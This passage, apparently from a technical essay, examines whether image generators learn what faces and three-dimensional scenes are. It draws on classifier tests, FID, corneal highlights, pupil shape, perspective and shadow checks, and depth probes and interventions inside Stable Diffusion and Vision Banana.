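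Rafi and colleagues conclude that generators make errors ranging from fine texture to the overall layout of the face, and that generated images are much further from real ones than people tend to think. They treat accuracies of 50 to 55 per cent as chance, which makes the generators look better than they should. With 28,000 test images, guessing would almost always score within about 0.6 points of 50 per cent, so even the 52.6 per cent accuracy from a single pixel probably reflects a real difference.

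### Which of these results concern faces

Classifiers' near-perfect scores on eyes, noses and mouths don't show that the generators draw these features badly. A classifier can also identify StyleGAN2 as the source of a 16-pixel patch from the middle of a portrait 96.3 per cent of the time. The patch shows only a bit of skin, so the classifier must be using some property of the pixels, and the same property would explain the scores on eyes, noses and mouths.

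The blurring results also need careful interpretation. Rafi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on CelebA portraits 64 pixels wide and faces generated by an early GAN. One classifier's accuracy rose from 91.7 to 96.2 per cent as they increased the blur from σ = 10 to σ = 30. Hardly anything recognisable remains at σ = 30, so the classifier may have been using tiny numerical differences in the blurred values. In their experiments on handwritten digits, they rounded the values after every operation to rule this out, but they describe no such step for faces.

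Classifiers can also tell real images from generated ones by traces of their file formats. Photographs that were once JPEG files keep traces of compression even when saved in a lossless format. Rafi and colleagues matched formats for CelebA, and for the cropped parts of FFHQ faces they checked that file sizes and average colours could not separate the two sets. For some datasets they also trained classifiers to separate two random halves of the real images, and reported chance accuracy on the digits. This control can reveal faults in how they split the data, but not differences in processing between real and generated images, because both halves are real.

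The landmark result is harder to dismiss because a list of positions doesn't preserve compression traces. But a program places the landmarks, and odd skin texture might slightly shift where it places the corner of a mouth. The bound would still hold for the program's output, but part of the difference would then come from texture rather than the geometry of the face.

*Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (Ristori, Bindini and colleagues, 2026) provides another reason to separate pixel traces from facial structure. The researchers trained one classifier for each of nine generators of FFHQ-style faces, then tested every classifier on the other generators' output. Each detected its own generator's faces but classified nearly all the others as real, so it had learned traces specific to one generator rather than errors common to generated faces. Classifiers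 trained on features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, were better at detecting faces from unfamiliar generators. Generated faces may therefore share errors that a classifier doesn't learn to use when an easier cue is available.

Detection tools can struggle where two-sample tests succeed because a detector has to recognise images from generators it wasn't trained on, while a two-sample test trains a new classifier for a known generator. Ramaswamy and Chockler, in *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, ran four ready-made detectors on 14,997 real and generated faces. The best achieved an F1 score, which combines missed fakes and false alarms, of 0.87, and two did little better than the 0.52 of random guessing. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?*, took detectors trained on older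 face forgeries and tested them on many kinds of images from newer generators. The best of the existing detectors scored 0.618, where chance is 0.5.

The three face generators date from 2020 to 2022, and current systems may not do as badly on landmarks. They are also harder to test. StyleGAN2 was trained on FFHQ, so FFHQ is the right standard for it. But text-to-image systems are trained on a wide mixture of pictures, and a request for "a portrait" doesn't specify which population of portraits the result should match. Rafi and colleagues found that classifiers could easily separate Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images from photographs of a thousand kinds of object, but some difference was to be expected because these systems were not trained to reproduce that collection.

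### Wrong faces or wrong proportions

Even a flawless landmark test would not show what the generator got wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of photographs show glasses but only 10 per cent of generated portraits do, and no generated portrait contains a mistake. Given equal numbers of each, a classifier that labels every face with glasses "real" and every other face "generated" will be right 55 per cent of the time. It can do this because the two collections differ in how often glasses appear, even though each generated portrait is perfect on its own.

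Small differences of this kind add up, so a classifier can often tell generated faces from real ones even if every face could belong to a living person. If fifteen unrelated traits, such as a tilted head or an open mouth, each appeared in 60 per cent of photographs and 40 per cent of generated portraits, a classifier that labelled a face real when it had at least eight of them would be right 79 per cent of the time. That is about as accurate as the landmark classifier for StyleGAN2.

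If generated faces are closer to the average, as Miller and colleagues' explanation suggests, a generator could produce plausible individuals but too few unusual ones. That bias would make each face more convincing to a viewer but the whole collection easier for a classifier to recognise. The evidence is mixed, though. In a pilot with 16 student portraits, Ramaswamy and Chockler had the generator FLUX repeatedly rework each picture, and the faces moved away from a set of classical proportions.

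Fifteen distortions of that size would mean that the generator had learned poorly how common different faces are. The statistical test rightly counts this as a failure, but it is a different failure from not learning how a face fits together. Rafi and colleagues made each handwritten digit equally common in the real and generated sets, but they describe no comparable matching of age, pose, expression or glasses for faces. Repeating the landmark test on matched portraits would show how much of the 78.3 per cent remains.

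### Why the standard quality score misses local errors

Developers seldom judge a generator by training a classifier against it. They usually report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better. To compute it, they pass real and generated images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects, and record its internal features for each image. They then compare the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features in the two collections:

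$$\text{FID} = |\mu_r - \mu_g|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\bigr),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated.

This loses information in two places. First, a network trained to recognise objects may ignore a bent spectacle frame or waxy skin, because neither changes what the object is. Second, the formula reduces thousands of images to averages, which a few botched faces barely change. It also misses differences that leave the mean and covariance unchanged. A feature that is $-1$ half the time and $+1$ the other half has mean 0 and variance 1, the same as a standard bell curve, so the formula would give a perfect score to two very different collections.

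In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) compared FID with human judgement. They saved 24 versions of a face GAN during training, with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68, and showed 20 people 720 generated faces and 720 photographs for about a third of a second each. In general, people judged faces from versions with better (lower) FIDs to be real more often, and they judged the best generated faces to be real more often than the photographs. But faces with badly drawn glasses or unnatural skin looked fake even when they came from a version with a good FID. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because FID rates a collection of images and cannot rate a single face.

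FID is also an uneven guide when comparing generators. Across the nine face generators that Ristori and colleagues examined, its correlation with the rate at which people misjudged whether an image was real was $-0.61$, so better (lower) scores tended to go with more human errors, as they should, but far from perfectly. For generators of ImageNet pictures, which cover many kinds of object, the correlation was $+0.37$, so worse scores went with slightly more human errors. A low FID is therefore poor evidence that each face is free of mistakes.

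### What detection says about the concept of a face

The near-perfect accuracies on full images rule out a perfect statistical match between generated and real images, but they are compatible with an excellent grasp of anatomy. A classifier could also easily separate a painter's portraits from photographs by the brushstrokes, even though the painter knows what a face is.

The landmark result is stronger evidence because it excludes surface details of how the images were rendered. It counts against the claim that these three generators had learned the distribution of human faces, and StyleGAN2 is closely related to the model that made Grace's portraits. But Grace claimed only that deep learning can learn what faces look like better than a person can. The result doesn't refute that, since 70,000 hand-drawn faces would surely fail the same test by a wider margin.

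Testing whether a generator has learned what a face is requires looking for errors that don't depend on how common a feature is. For example, a portrait is wrong if its two eyes reflect lamps in incompatible positions, even if the rest of the collection has the same mix of features as the population.

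## Do generated faces obey anatomy, light and perspective?

A broken physical constraint is better evidence of surface imitation than a classifier's success, because no camera could have taken the picture.

### Four constraints

The cornea, the clear front of the eye, acts as a small curved mirror that reflects a wide view of the surroundings. *EyeQ* (2026) describes earlier research that modelled the stereo geometry between a person's two eyes to locate the reflected objects. Because of the same geometry, a lamp's reflections in the two eyes must be consistent, unless something blocks the lamp from one eye.

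The second constraint is anatomical. A healthy pupil is nearly circular, so it looks circular from the front and elliptical from the side.

The third comes from perspective. A camera with focal length $f$ puts a point at $(X, Y, Z)$ in the scene at $(fX/Z,\ fY/Z)$ in the picture. If the point moves a distance $t$ along a line with direction $(a, b, c)$, its image is at

$$\left(\frac{f(X + ta)}{Z + tc},\ \frac{f(Y + tb)}{Z + tc}\right),$$

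which approaches $(fa/c,\ fb/c)$ as $t$ grows. The starting point has dropped out, so all lines with the same direction head for the same vanishing point. The exception is lines that don't recede from the camera ($c = 0$), which stay parallel in the picture.

Shadows follow a similar rule. Light travels in a straight line from a lamp past the corner of a box to the shadow of that corner. Straight lines stay straight in a photograph, so a line drawn from the shadow through the corner must lead to the lamp's position in the picture, which may lie outside the frame. Lines from other objects lit by the same lamp must lead there too. If the lamp is behind the camera, the lines instead meet when extended the other way, past the shadows. Farid (2022), in *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text*, notes that this holds for the sun as well as a desk lamp, and for shadows on any surface. The check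 needs at least three lines, because two nearly always cross.

### Highlights and pupils

In *Exposing GAN-generated Faces Using Inconsistent Corneal Specular Highlights*, Hu, Li and Lyu (2020) compared StyleGAN2 faces from thispersondoesnotexist.com, the website that Grace cites, with FFHQ photographs. Their program finds both corneas and keeps the pixels that are clearly brighter than the iris. It then slides one eye's highlights over the other's and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The resulting score ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical highlights.

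The photographs scored much higher than the generated faces, whose two eyes often had highlights that differed in number, shape or arrangement. Hu and colleagues report a clear separation between the two sets of scores but no error rate. The method assumes what they call a portrait setting, in which the sitter faces the camera, the lamps are far away, and light from every lamp reaches both eyes. A real photograph can fail the test if a lamp is very close or its light reaches only one eye.

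Because the program aligns the highlights, it misses those that have the right shape but are in the wrong place. A reader can check for this by hand in a portrait whose sitter looks into the lens, by finding the same highlight in both eyes and measuring how far it lies to the right of the centre of each iris, counting left as negative, then dividing by the width of the iris. For example, if the irises are 50 pixels wide and the highlight is 10 pixels to the right of centre in the eye on the left of the picture and 10 pixels to the left in the other, the offsets are $+0.20$ and $-0.20$, a gap of 0.40.

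To see whether a real lamp could cause this gap, note that a highlight appears where the surface of the cornea faces halfway between the lamp and the camera. If the eyes are a distance $s$ apart and the lamp is a distance $d$ away, its direction differs between the eyes by an angle of about $s/d$. The highlight's position on the cornea shifts by half that angle. For a cornea with radius $r$, an iris of width $w$ and a distant camera, the gap in iris widths is therefore

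$$\text{gap} \approx \frac{rs}{2wd}.$$

If $r$ is about 8 mm, $s$ about 63 mm and $w$ about 12 mm, the gap is about 21 mm divided by $d$. A lamp one metre away produces a gap of 0.02, or one pixel in this example. A gap of 0.40 would require a lamp roughly five centimetres from the face, where it would be easy to notice. No lamp position can explain two highlights that are both clearly shifted outwards, away from the nose. Estimates of the centres can easily be off by two or three pixels, so a gap is only informative if it is well above 0.05.

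*Eyes Tell All* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether pupil shape distinguishes real faces from generated ones, a method that requires no assumptions about light sources. The study used 1,600 FFHQ photographs and 1,600 generated faces from the same website, including only pictures in which the software could find the pupils. The software traced each pupil, fitted the closest ellipse, and measured how well the two shapes agreed within four pixels of the edge. Averaged over both eyes, this score separated real from generated faces with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. This means that if you pick one real and one generated face at random, the real one has the more regular pupils 91 per cent of the time.

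An AUC of 0.91 requires a total variation distance of at least $1 - \sqrt{2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.58$ between the two sets of scores. So more than half of these StyleGAN2 faces would need different pupils for their scores to match those of the photographs. Some of the difference may come from the tracing, because poor lighting or a partly hidden eye can make the software trace a round pupil as ragged. Certain eye diseases also make real people's pupils irregular, but these are rare. Guo and colleagues show similarly irregular pupils in examples from three other GANs, including StyleGAN3.

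The mismatched highlights fit the idea that a generator gets each region right but fails to coordinate distant ones, but the irregular pupils don't, because a pupil's outline lies within one small region. If the generator had merely pasted in eyes from photographs, the pupils would have been round.

### Rooms, shadows and mirrors

A close-up of a face contains few straight lines or cast shadows, so tests of perspective mostly use other scenes. Farid ran three small tests, each with 25 images, on DALL·E 2, a text-to-image system that OpenAI released in 2022.

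In the first, he asked for kitchens with tiled floors. The lines between the tiles met at consistent vanishing points to within a few pixels. The countertop edges ran alongside the tiles and should have shared a vanishing point with them, but did not in any of the 25 kitchens. He then asked for three cubes on a sunny pavement. The lines drawn from the shadows through the cubes did not meet at a single light in any of the 25 pictures, although the shadows looked right at first glance. The last test was a toy dinosaur and its reflection in a mirror. The reflection obviously did not belong to the scene in all but three pictures. He analysed two of the better ones and found that their geometry was wrong too.

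*Lighting (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) reports the same pattern for light in DALL·E 2 images. The overall lighting was mostly similar to that in natural photographs, but it could vary widely from one part of an image to another.

Farid checked his pictures by hand. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, automated the job for hundreds of thousands of indoor and outdoor scenes. They captioned real photographs and used the generator Kandinsky 3 to make new pictures from the captions. Then they trained three classifiers on geometric information instead of pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, another the straight line segments in the picture, and the third a map of how each point is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points.

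To rule out pixel traces, Sarkar and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the images themselves and set aside for testing the images on which it did no better than chance. On these hard images, the best geometric classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes and 0.84 for outdoor ones. The geometric classifiers also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and two other generators that were not in their training data, but they failed on images from a fifth, DeepFloyd.

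This is good evidence that the geometry of generated scenes differs from that of photographs, but the difference need not come from errors in perspective or lighting. A generator that made too many images of rooms seen straight on would produce an unusual set of lines without breaking any rule of perspective. Sarkar and colleagues report that simple statistics of the geometric cues detect generated images better than chance, though less well than the trained classifiers. Some of the AUC may therefore come from generators producing correct views in the wrong proportions. The paper also includes individual errors, such as two chairs in one room whose shadows imply different light sources, but these examples don't show how much of the classifiers' accuracy depends on such errors.

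### Which errors have gone

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *How to Distinguish AI-Generated Images from Authentic Photographs*, sort the visible errors of diffusion models into five kinds:

- *Anatomical*, such as extra or merged fingers, pupils that are misaligned or not circular, too many teeth, or teeth that overlap the lips.
- *Stylistic*, such as waxy skin or the look of a film still.
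- *Functional*, such as a stethoscope whose earpieces merge.
- *Physical*, meaning shadows, reflections and perspective that could not occur.
- *Sociocultural*, such as colleagues hugging in a Japanese office.

Only some of these break a constraint. Waxy skin may come from photo editing, and an unlikely hug is still possible. The guide also warns that real photographs can look wrong, and includes one of Joe Biden in which low resolution makes his eyes look like black hollows.

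Close-up portraits show the fewest signs of being generated, according to the guide, because the pose is standard and the background is often blurred. Full-length figures and groups offer more chances for error, and small faces in a group are often badly formed even when the same generator makes a flawless portrait. Grace's evidence therefore came from the easiest case for a generator. Kamali and colleagues illustrate these errors with Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly images but don't count how many errors occur, so we can't tell from their guide how fast the errors are disappearing.

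Newer generators have largely stopped making some of the early mistakes. According to Hu and colleagues, the first StyleGAN produced lopsided faces and eyes of different colours, and StyleGAN2 eliminated both. *GAN-generated Faces Detection* (2022) reports that highlights in early GAN faces were often missing or just white blobs, which StyleGAN2 also largely corrected. In *Exploring Specular Reflection Inconsistency for Generalizable Face Forgery Detection* (2026), Fei, Jia and colleagues write that fake faces almost never have an impossible overall shape, and that diffusion models now shade faces realistically enough to weaken older detectors based on lighting.

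Fei and colleagues look for errors in the shiny spots on the skin instead. In a standard model of lighting, the colour of a point on the face is

$$C = T\left(A + D\,\langle n, l\rangle + D\,\langle r, v\rangle^{k}\right),$$

where $T$ is the colour of the skin, $A$ the background light and $D$ the strength of the lamp. The first angle bracket is the cosine of the angle between the surface's facing direction $n$ and the direction of the lamp $l$. The second is the cosine of the angle between the direction $r$ in which light bounces off the skin and the direction $v$ of the camera. Raising it to the power $k$ makes the shine fall off quickly. With $k = 20$, a point 30 degrees off the mirror direction gets only 6 per cent of the peak brightness. A small error in the shape of the nose will therefore visibly misplace the shine on it.

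Fei and colleagues used software that fits a three-dimensional head to a picture, estimates the skin and the smooth lighting, and treats what remains as shine. They trained detectors on an older collection of manipulated videos and tested them on DiFF, a collection of over 500,000 faces from diffusion models. A detector that received only the picture had an AUC of 0.66, one that received only the estimated shine had 0.74, and the full system had 0.87. The estimated shine also includes anything else the fit missed, so these figures don't prove that the highlights are physically impossible. Blurring the test images lowered the full system's AUC only to 0.84, which makes fine pixel traces a less likely explanation. However, the DiFF images are from 2024 or earlier.

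Evidence on newer systems is patchier. In *VERITAS*, Tan, Lan and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset that includes faces from FLUX1.1-Pro and GPT-4o. They inspected a subset of the images by eye and sorted the flaws into obvious structural ones, subtle ones and violations of physical law. However, the dataset also contains older face swaps, and the categories don't show which generator made which mistake.

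*PICABench* (2025) scores successive models on editing pictures rather than generating them, and it is not specific to faces. The table gives the accuracy, out of 100, of two Google models (Nano Banana) and two OpenAI models (GPT-Image).

| | Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-1 | GPT-Image-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | 56.0 | 61.4 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Refraction | 56.6 | 60.1 | 61.8 | 62.3 |
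| Deformation | 47.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 57.2 |
| All categories | 55.4 | 63.3 | 57.8 | 67.0 |

Both newer models did better in every row, but their scores for reflections were still far from perfect. Reflections have probably improved a good deal since DALL·E 2, which got most of them obviously wrong, but the two tests are too different to measure the improvement.

### Painters make these mistakes too

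One reply to this evidence is that a person can know what a face is and still paint its reflections wrongly. Wijntjes (2018), in *Annotating shadows, highlights and faces*, measured the highlights in the eyes of faces in the Rijksmuseum's paintings. Of 318 faces lit from above, 184 had highlights shifted towards the nose relative to each other, as a nearby light requires, and 134 had them shifted the other way. The painters were therefore correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if they had ignored the matter. Many of the 134 may not be real mistakes, since the correct difference is tiny when the light is far away, and a slip of the brush could reverse it.

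Wijntjes also measured the people in ten cityscapes by Canaletto. In seven of them, a figure's distance from the horizon explained at least 99 per cent of the variation in its height, so Canaletto was very good at perspective. But he usually painted sunlight coming from directly left or right, so the shadows run parallel to the picture and he didn't have to make them converge. Wijntjes's impression is that painters hardly ever follow the rule for converging shadows, though he notes that nobody had studied this thoroughly. Viewers seldom notice such errors, so painters have little reason to avoid them.

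The comparison with a painter shows why a wrong reflection doesn't show that a generator lacks a concept of a face. Reflections depend on how light behaves, and someone can know faces well without having mastered optics. This argument applies less to ragged pupils, which are errors about eyes. A painter can also show knowledge in other ways, such as by saying where the lamp stood or correcting the highlight when someone points it out. The nearest equivalent for a generator is to test whether the model represents depth and lighting internally.

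### Limits of capacity

If an error disappears in a larger generator, the smaller one may have lacked capacity. We could then infer little from the error about what this way of learning can achieve. Farid noted that Google's Parti became much more realistic as it grew from 350 million to 20 billion parameters, and he thought that consistent perspective might be only a matter of time. Sarkar and colleagues did not expect more data to be enough, because correct shadows and perspective require precise coordination across the whole picture. They suspected that this would take a new kind of generator.

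Another possible explanation is that training does little to correct errors in these details. Training a diffusion model that works directly on pixels reduces an error averaged over the whole image. Two highlights of 20 pixels each make up 0.004 per cent of a portrait 1,024 pixels square, so a mismatch between them barely changes the average.

*Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds a perspective term to the penalty used in training. For training pictures with known vanishing points, the software sweeps a line around each vanishing point and measures how strongly the picture's edges follow it. The penalty increases when these measurements differ between the model's version and the original. People preferred images from a version of Stable Diffusion 2 tuned this way to those from the untuned model about 70 per cent of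 the time. The tuning didn't enlarge the network, so its size can't have been the only obstacle. But the tuned model had also received extra training on a specialised set of pictures, which may explain part of the gain, and people's preferences are an indirect measure of correct perspective.

The improvement in newer generators therefore makes the older errors weaker evidence that machine learning can only imitate surfaces. But a generator could avoid these errors without representing lamps and heads. When the lamps are far away, it can pass Hu and colleagues' test by copying the highlight from one eye into the other. With a candle 25 centimetres from the face, the highlight's position should differ between the two irises by about 0.08 iris widths, or four pixels if the iris is 50 pixels wide. Copying would leave no difference, so a generator that kept getting it right as the candle moved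 closer or further away would be much harder to dismiss as an imitator.

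## Do image generators represent three-dimensional structure internally?

A generator that kept the highlights in both eyes consistent as a candle moved might compute them from a representation of the candle and the head, or it might use a shortcut that gives the same result. We can't fully tell which from the pictures alone. Researchers therefore look inside the model for a variable that represents part of the three-dimensional scene, then change it and check whether the picture changes to match. The experiments below mostly concern depth, the distance from the camera to each part of the scene, because other programs can estimate it from a finished picture.

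### How a probe can mislead

For each region of a picture, a layer of the generator produces a list of numbers, its activations $a_1, \dots, a_c$. A linear probe estimates the region's depth as a weighted sum,

$$\hat{d} = w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2 + \dots + w_c a_c,$$

and training chooses the weights that make these estimates as accurate as possible.

A more powerful probe may succeed by computing something the generator doesn't. Suppose one activation is $+1$ if the light comes from the left and $-1$ if it comes from the right, and another is $+1$ if the sitter faces left and $-1$ if the sitter faces right. The sitter faces the light when the two numbers have the same sign. No weighted sum can sort all four combinations correctly, but a small neural network can do so by multiplying the two numbers. The probe's accuracy would then suggest that the generator had computed whether its sitters face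 the light, even though only the probe had.

Linear probes can mislead too. A probe with as many weights as examples can fit almost any labels, so researchers test it on pictures it wasn't trained on. They also train the same kind of probe on a copy of the generator with random weights, because such a copy still preserves some information about a picture and a probe can sometimes recover a property from it. If the probe does equally well on the random copy, the generator's training contributed nothing to the probe's accuracy. Even if the probe does much better on the trained generator, researchers still need an intervention to show that the generator uses the property.

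### Depth in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, applied all three checks to an early version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures without depth information. They generated 1,000 pictures, using 15 denoising steps for each. Generated scenes have no true depth to measure, so the researchers used the program MiDaS to estimate depth and another, TRACER, to outline the main object in each picture. They discarded unsuitable pictures, such as corrupted images and comic art without depth, which left 246 for training the probes and 371 for testing them.

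The probes were linear and used the activations at one position at a time, with the same weights everywhere, so they could not compute depth by comparing neighbouring regions. Chen and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 16 self-attention layers at each step. They measured the overlap between the predicted region and the main object with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. A perfect match scores 1.

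| Source of the activations | Overlap with main object | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, step 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Generator, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Random copy, step 15 (best result) | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The autoencoder is the part that converts Stable Diffusion's compressed working version of a picture into pixels. Its poor depth scores suggest that the compressed picture doesn't contain depth in an easily readable form. If guessing the same depth every time would give an error of about 0.95, like the random copy's, then the probe on the trained generator accounts for roughly three quarters of the variation in depth. Some of that accuracy may come from simple regularities, such as the floor at the bottom of a picture being nearer than the wall above it.

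The information appears early. In one example, the activations outlined the main object at the second step, when the decoded picture still looked like noise. In another, they contained the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while MiDaS could not make out the room in the emerging picture until step 11. Chen and colleagues find this surprising, but a diffusion model's training rewards it for recovering the coarse layout while the noise is still heavy. In addition, MiDaS and TRACER were trained on ordinary photographs, so their failure on noisy pictures is weak evidence about what those pictures contain.

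Convolutional layers held less depth information than self-attention layers. They held more only where the network had shrunk the picture to 8 by 8 positions, so that a small filter covered much of the scene. This fits with the finding that Kamb and Ganguli's patch theory performed worse on a network with self-attention.

### Moving an object from the inside

To find out whether the generator uses this information, Chen and colleagues tried to move objects by changing only the activations. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, about a fifth of the picture's width. Then they regenerated the picture from the same prompt and starting noise. During the first five steps, they paused the network at the chosen layers, adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and resumed the calculation. They did not intervene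 in the remaining steps.

They did this five times for each test picture, 1,855 times in all. The main object in the new pictures had a median overlap of 0.69 with the shifted outline, compared with 0.46 for the original pictures. In a similar experiment, they shifted the whole depth map and intervened during the first three steps. The median difference between the requested depth and the picture's depth was 0.63, compared with 1.02 without the intervention.

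This is good evidence that the generator uses these activations to position objects. It's weaker evidence that the generator uses depth, because shifting a depth map sideways also shifts the outlines in it. A generator that represented only the picture's two-dimensional layout could respond the same way.

In a smaller experiment that addressed depth more directly, Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into the depth map and moved it further back in stages. A new object appeared at the right place in the picture and receded as they increased its depth. In one example it also became smaller, but this is weak evidence because the researchers had already shrunk the distant object in the depth map to respect perspective. The blur that appeared in other examples is more interesting because a depth map contains no blur, so the generator must have added it, as a camera focused on the foreground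 would. The researchers edited these maps by hand and report no success rate.

### Turning a head in a GAN

Chen and colleagues' pictures included people, furniture, vehicles and animals, but their experiments did not single out faces. In a face GAN, researchers can also intervene on the latent code. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) criticises how networks organise what they learn, but accepts that GANs' latent codes are surprisingly interpretable. Moving a code in a particular direction often changes the picture in a meaningful way. For a face, it might change the angle of the head, the sitter's age or the lighting.

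If $v$ is a direction for head angle, the pictures $G(z + \alpha v)$ should show the same person turning as $\alpha$ grows. We can look for such a direction by generating thousands of faces, using another program to estimate the angle of each head, and training a linear probe to predict the angle from the latent code. The probe's weights give a candidate for $v$.

A convincing turn could still be a matter of sliding features across a flat picture. Geometry provides a check. Seen from far away, a point that starts at horizontal position $X$, at a distance $Z$ in front of the axis of the neck, appears at

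$$x = X\cos\theta + Z\sin\theta$$

after the head turns by an angle $\theta$. Say the tip of the nose is 11 centimetres in front of the axis and the bridge 9 centimetres, both on the midline of the face. After a turn of 20 degrees, they appear 3.8 and 3.1 centimetres from the centre. Dividing the gap of 0.7 by $\sin 20°$ recovers the two-centimetre difference in depth. At 30 degrees the gap should grow to one centimetre. If the features only slid together across a flat face, there would be no gap at either angle.

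A program could repeat this for many points and recover the shape of a head from a generator that had learned only from flat photographs. This would show that the generator's views are consistent with a solid head. But the program would be getting the shape from the pictures, and the generator might still have no internal variable for the depth of the nose.

To relight a face correctly, a generator also has to keep the skin's own colour (albedo) separate from the direction each part of the surface faces (its normal). Bhattad and colleagues made a strong claim in the title of their 2023 paper, *StyleGAN knows normal, depth, albedo, and more*. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, among many earlier papers that found some visual understanding in the features of generative models. As with depth, reading albedo from the features is only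 the first step. The next is to intervene on the light, which should change the shading across the whole face but leave freckles and lipstick unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues make two objections to relying on latent directions. Earlier research found that the directions still reflect biases in the training pictures, and they only describe how to control a generator from outside. A direction that smoothly turns the head doesn't show whether the generator uses one rule or two to draw the ears.

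### Turning a generator into a depth estimator

In the largest recent experiment, Gabeur and colleagues continued training Google's commercial image generator, Nano Banana Pro, on its original data mixed with a small proportion of examples of standard computer-vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, outputs its answers as images. For example, a user can ask it to colour every skateboard pure yellow, and a simple program then picks out the yellow pixels.

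For depth, the researchers needed a code that turns distances into colours and back. They first converted a distance of $d$ metres into a number between 0 and 1,

$$f(d) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{d}{10}\right)^{-2},$$

so that 1, 10 and 100 metres become 0.17, 0.75 and 0.99. Each number corresponds to a colour on a path from black to white. Nearby distances take up most of the path, which makes the code more precise where accuracy usually matters most.

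The table compares Vision Banana with specialist systems. The third column gives the best rival in Gabeur and colleagues' summary. These rivals had not trained on the test's own data, except for Lotus-2, the surface-normal specialist, which had trained on one of the four datasets used for the last row. The fourth column gives the best listed system that had trained on the test's own data.

| Task and test | Vision Banana | Best rival | Trained on the test's data |
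|---|---|---|---|
| Label every pixel of a street scene (Cityscapes) | 69.9 | 65.2 | 84.2 |
| Outline a described object (RefCOCOg) | 73.8 | 73.4 | 83.8 |
| Outline an object from an indirect description (ReasonSeg) | 79.3 | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| Outline each object of a kind separately (SA-Co/Gold) | 47.5 | 24.6 | 61.2 |
| Depth, average of four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 | – |
| Surface normals, average error (lower is better) | 18.9° | 19.6° | – |

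The depth score is the share of points whose estimated distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true one. Vision Banana is compared here with Depth Anything 3, a specialist depth estimator. Its success on real photographs is impressive because it learned depth only from computer-rendered scenes and needs no information about the camera. But on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes outside that four-dataset average, it scored 0.643, while the specialist UniK3D scored 0.840. Two of its segmentation tests also used Gemini language models, to turn the indirect description into a plain one on ReasonSeg and to determine whether the object was in the picture on SA-Co/Gold.

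### What fine-tuning reveals about the original model

Gabeur and colleagues conclude that the generator already had internal representations suited to these tasks, and that the extra training mainly taught it how to present its answers. Three results support this. Other researchers had already got untuned generators to draw pictures that resemble depth maps, though the format wasn't precise enough to compete on benchmarks. Vision Banana also handled elaborate descriptions in tasks where its extra training had included only simpler ones. And it still generated and edited pictures about as well as the original generator. People preferred its pictures to the original's 53.5 per cent of the time for generation and 47.8 per cent for editing.

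But fine-tuning can change any part of a network, so it is a far more powerful probe than a weighted sum. Like the small network that multiplies two activations, it could build a calculation that the original model never performed. The paper describes the proportion of vision examples as very low, but a low proportion can still be a large number, since one per cent of a billion pictures is ten million. A useful control would be to give the same vision examples to a network of the same design that had never been trained to generate pictures, like Chen and colleagues' random copy. If that network needed vastly more examples to reach the same scores, the difference would be due to generative training. The paper's main text does not include this comparison.

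Even then, the result would show only that what a model learns by generating pictures helps it estimate depth in a photograph, not that it uses depth when it generates an image. Nano Banana Pro, the model behind Vision Banana, still got many reflections wrong in the PICABench editing tests. It may contain good information about a room's geometry and still fail to use it when it generates reflections.

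### Two networks that draw the same skull

We also can't tell much about how a generator organises depth just by finding it there. In *Structured Generative Models for Scene Understanding*, Williams (2023) describes what might be a good organisation, in which each object has its own variables for shape, texture and pose, and the whole scene shares variables for the lighting and camera. Most generators instead use one undivided code for the scene. Williams argues that this makes it hard to make specific edits, such as changing the colour of a bedspread.

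Kumar and colleagues go further and argue that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised networks even when the output is perfect. Their main example is two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network draws only this picture. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. The networks are unusually easy to inspect because recording a neuron's activation at every pixel gives a picture of what that neuron does.

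The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they found interesting from 15 at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the networks behind the chosen pictures and occasionally added neurons or connections. To make the second network, the researchers rearranged the evolved network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to reproduce the skull. They used gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly and slightly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error.

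In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and distinct neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, most neurons show irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the picture don't match until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the first kind of organisation unified and factored, because it handles each regularity in one place and keeps independent features apart. They call the second fractured and entangled, because it splits one regularity into several disconnected pieces, which interfere with features that should be independent.

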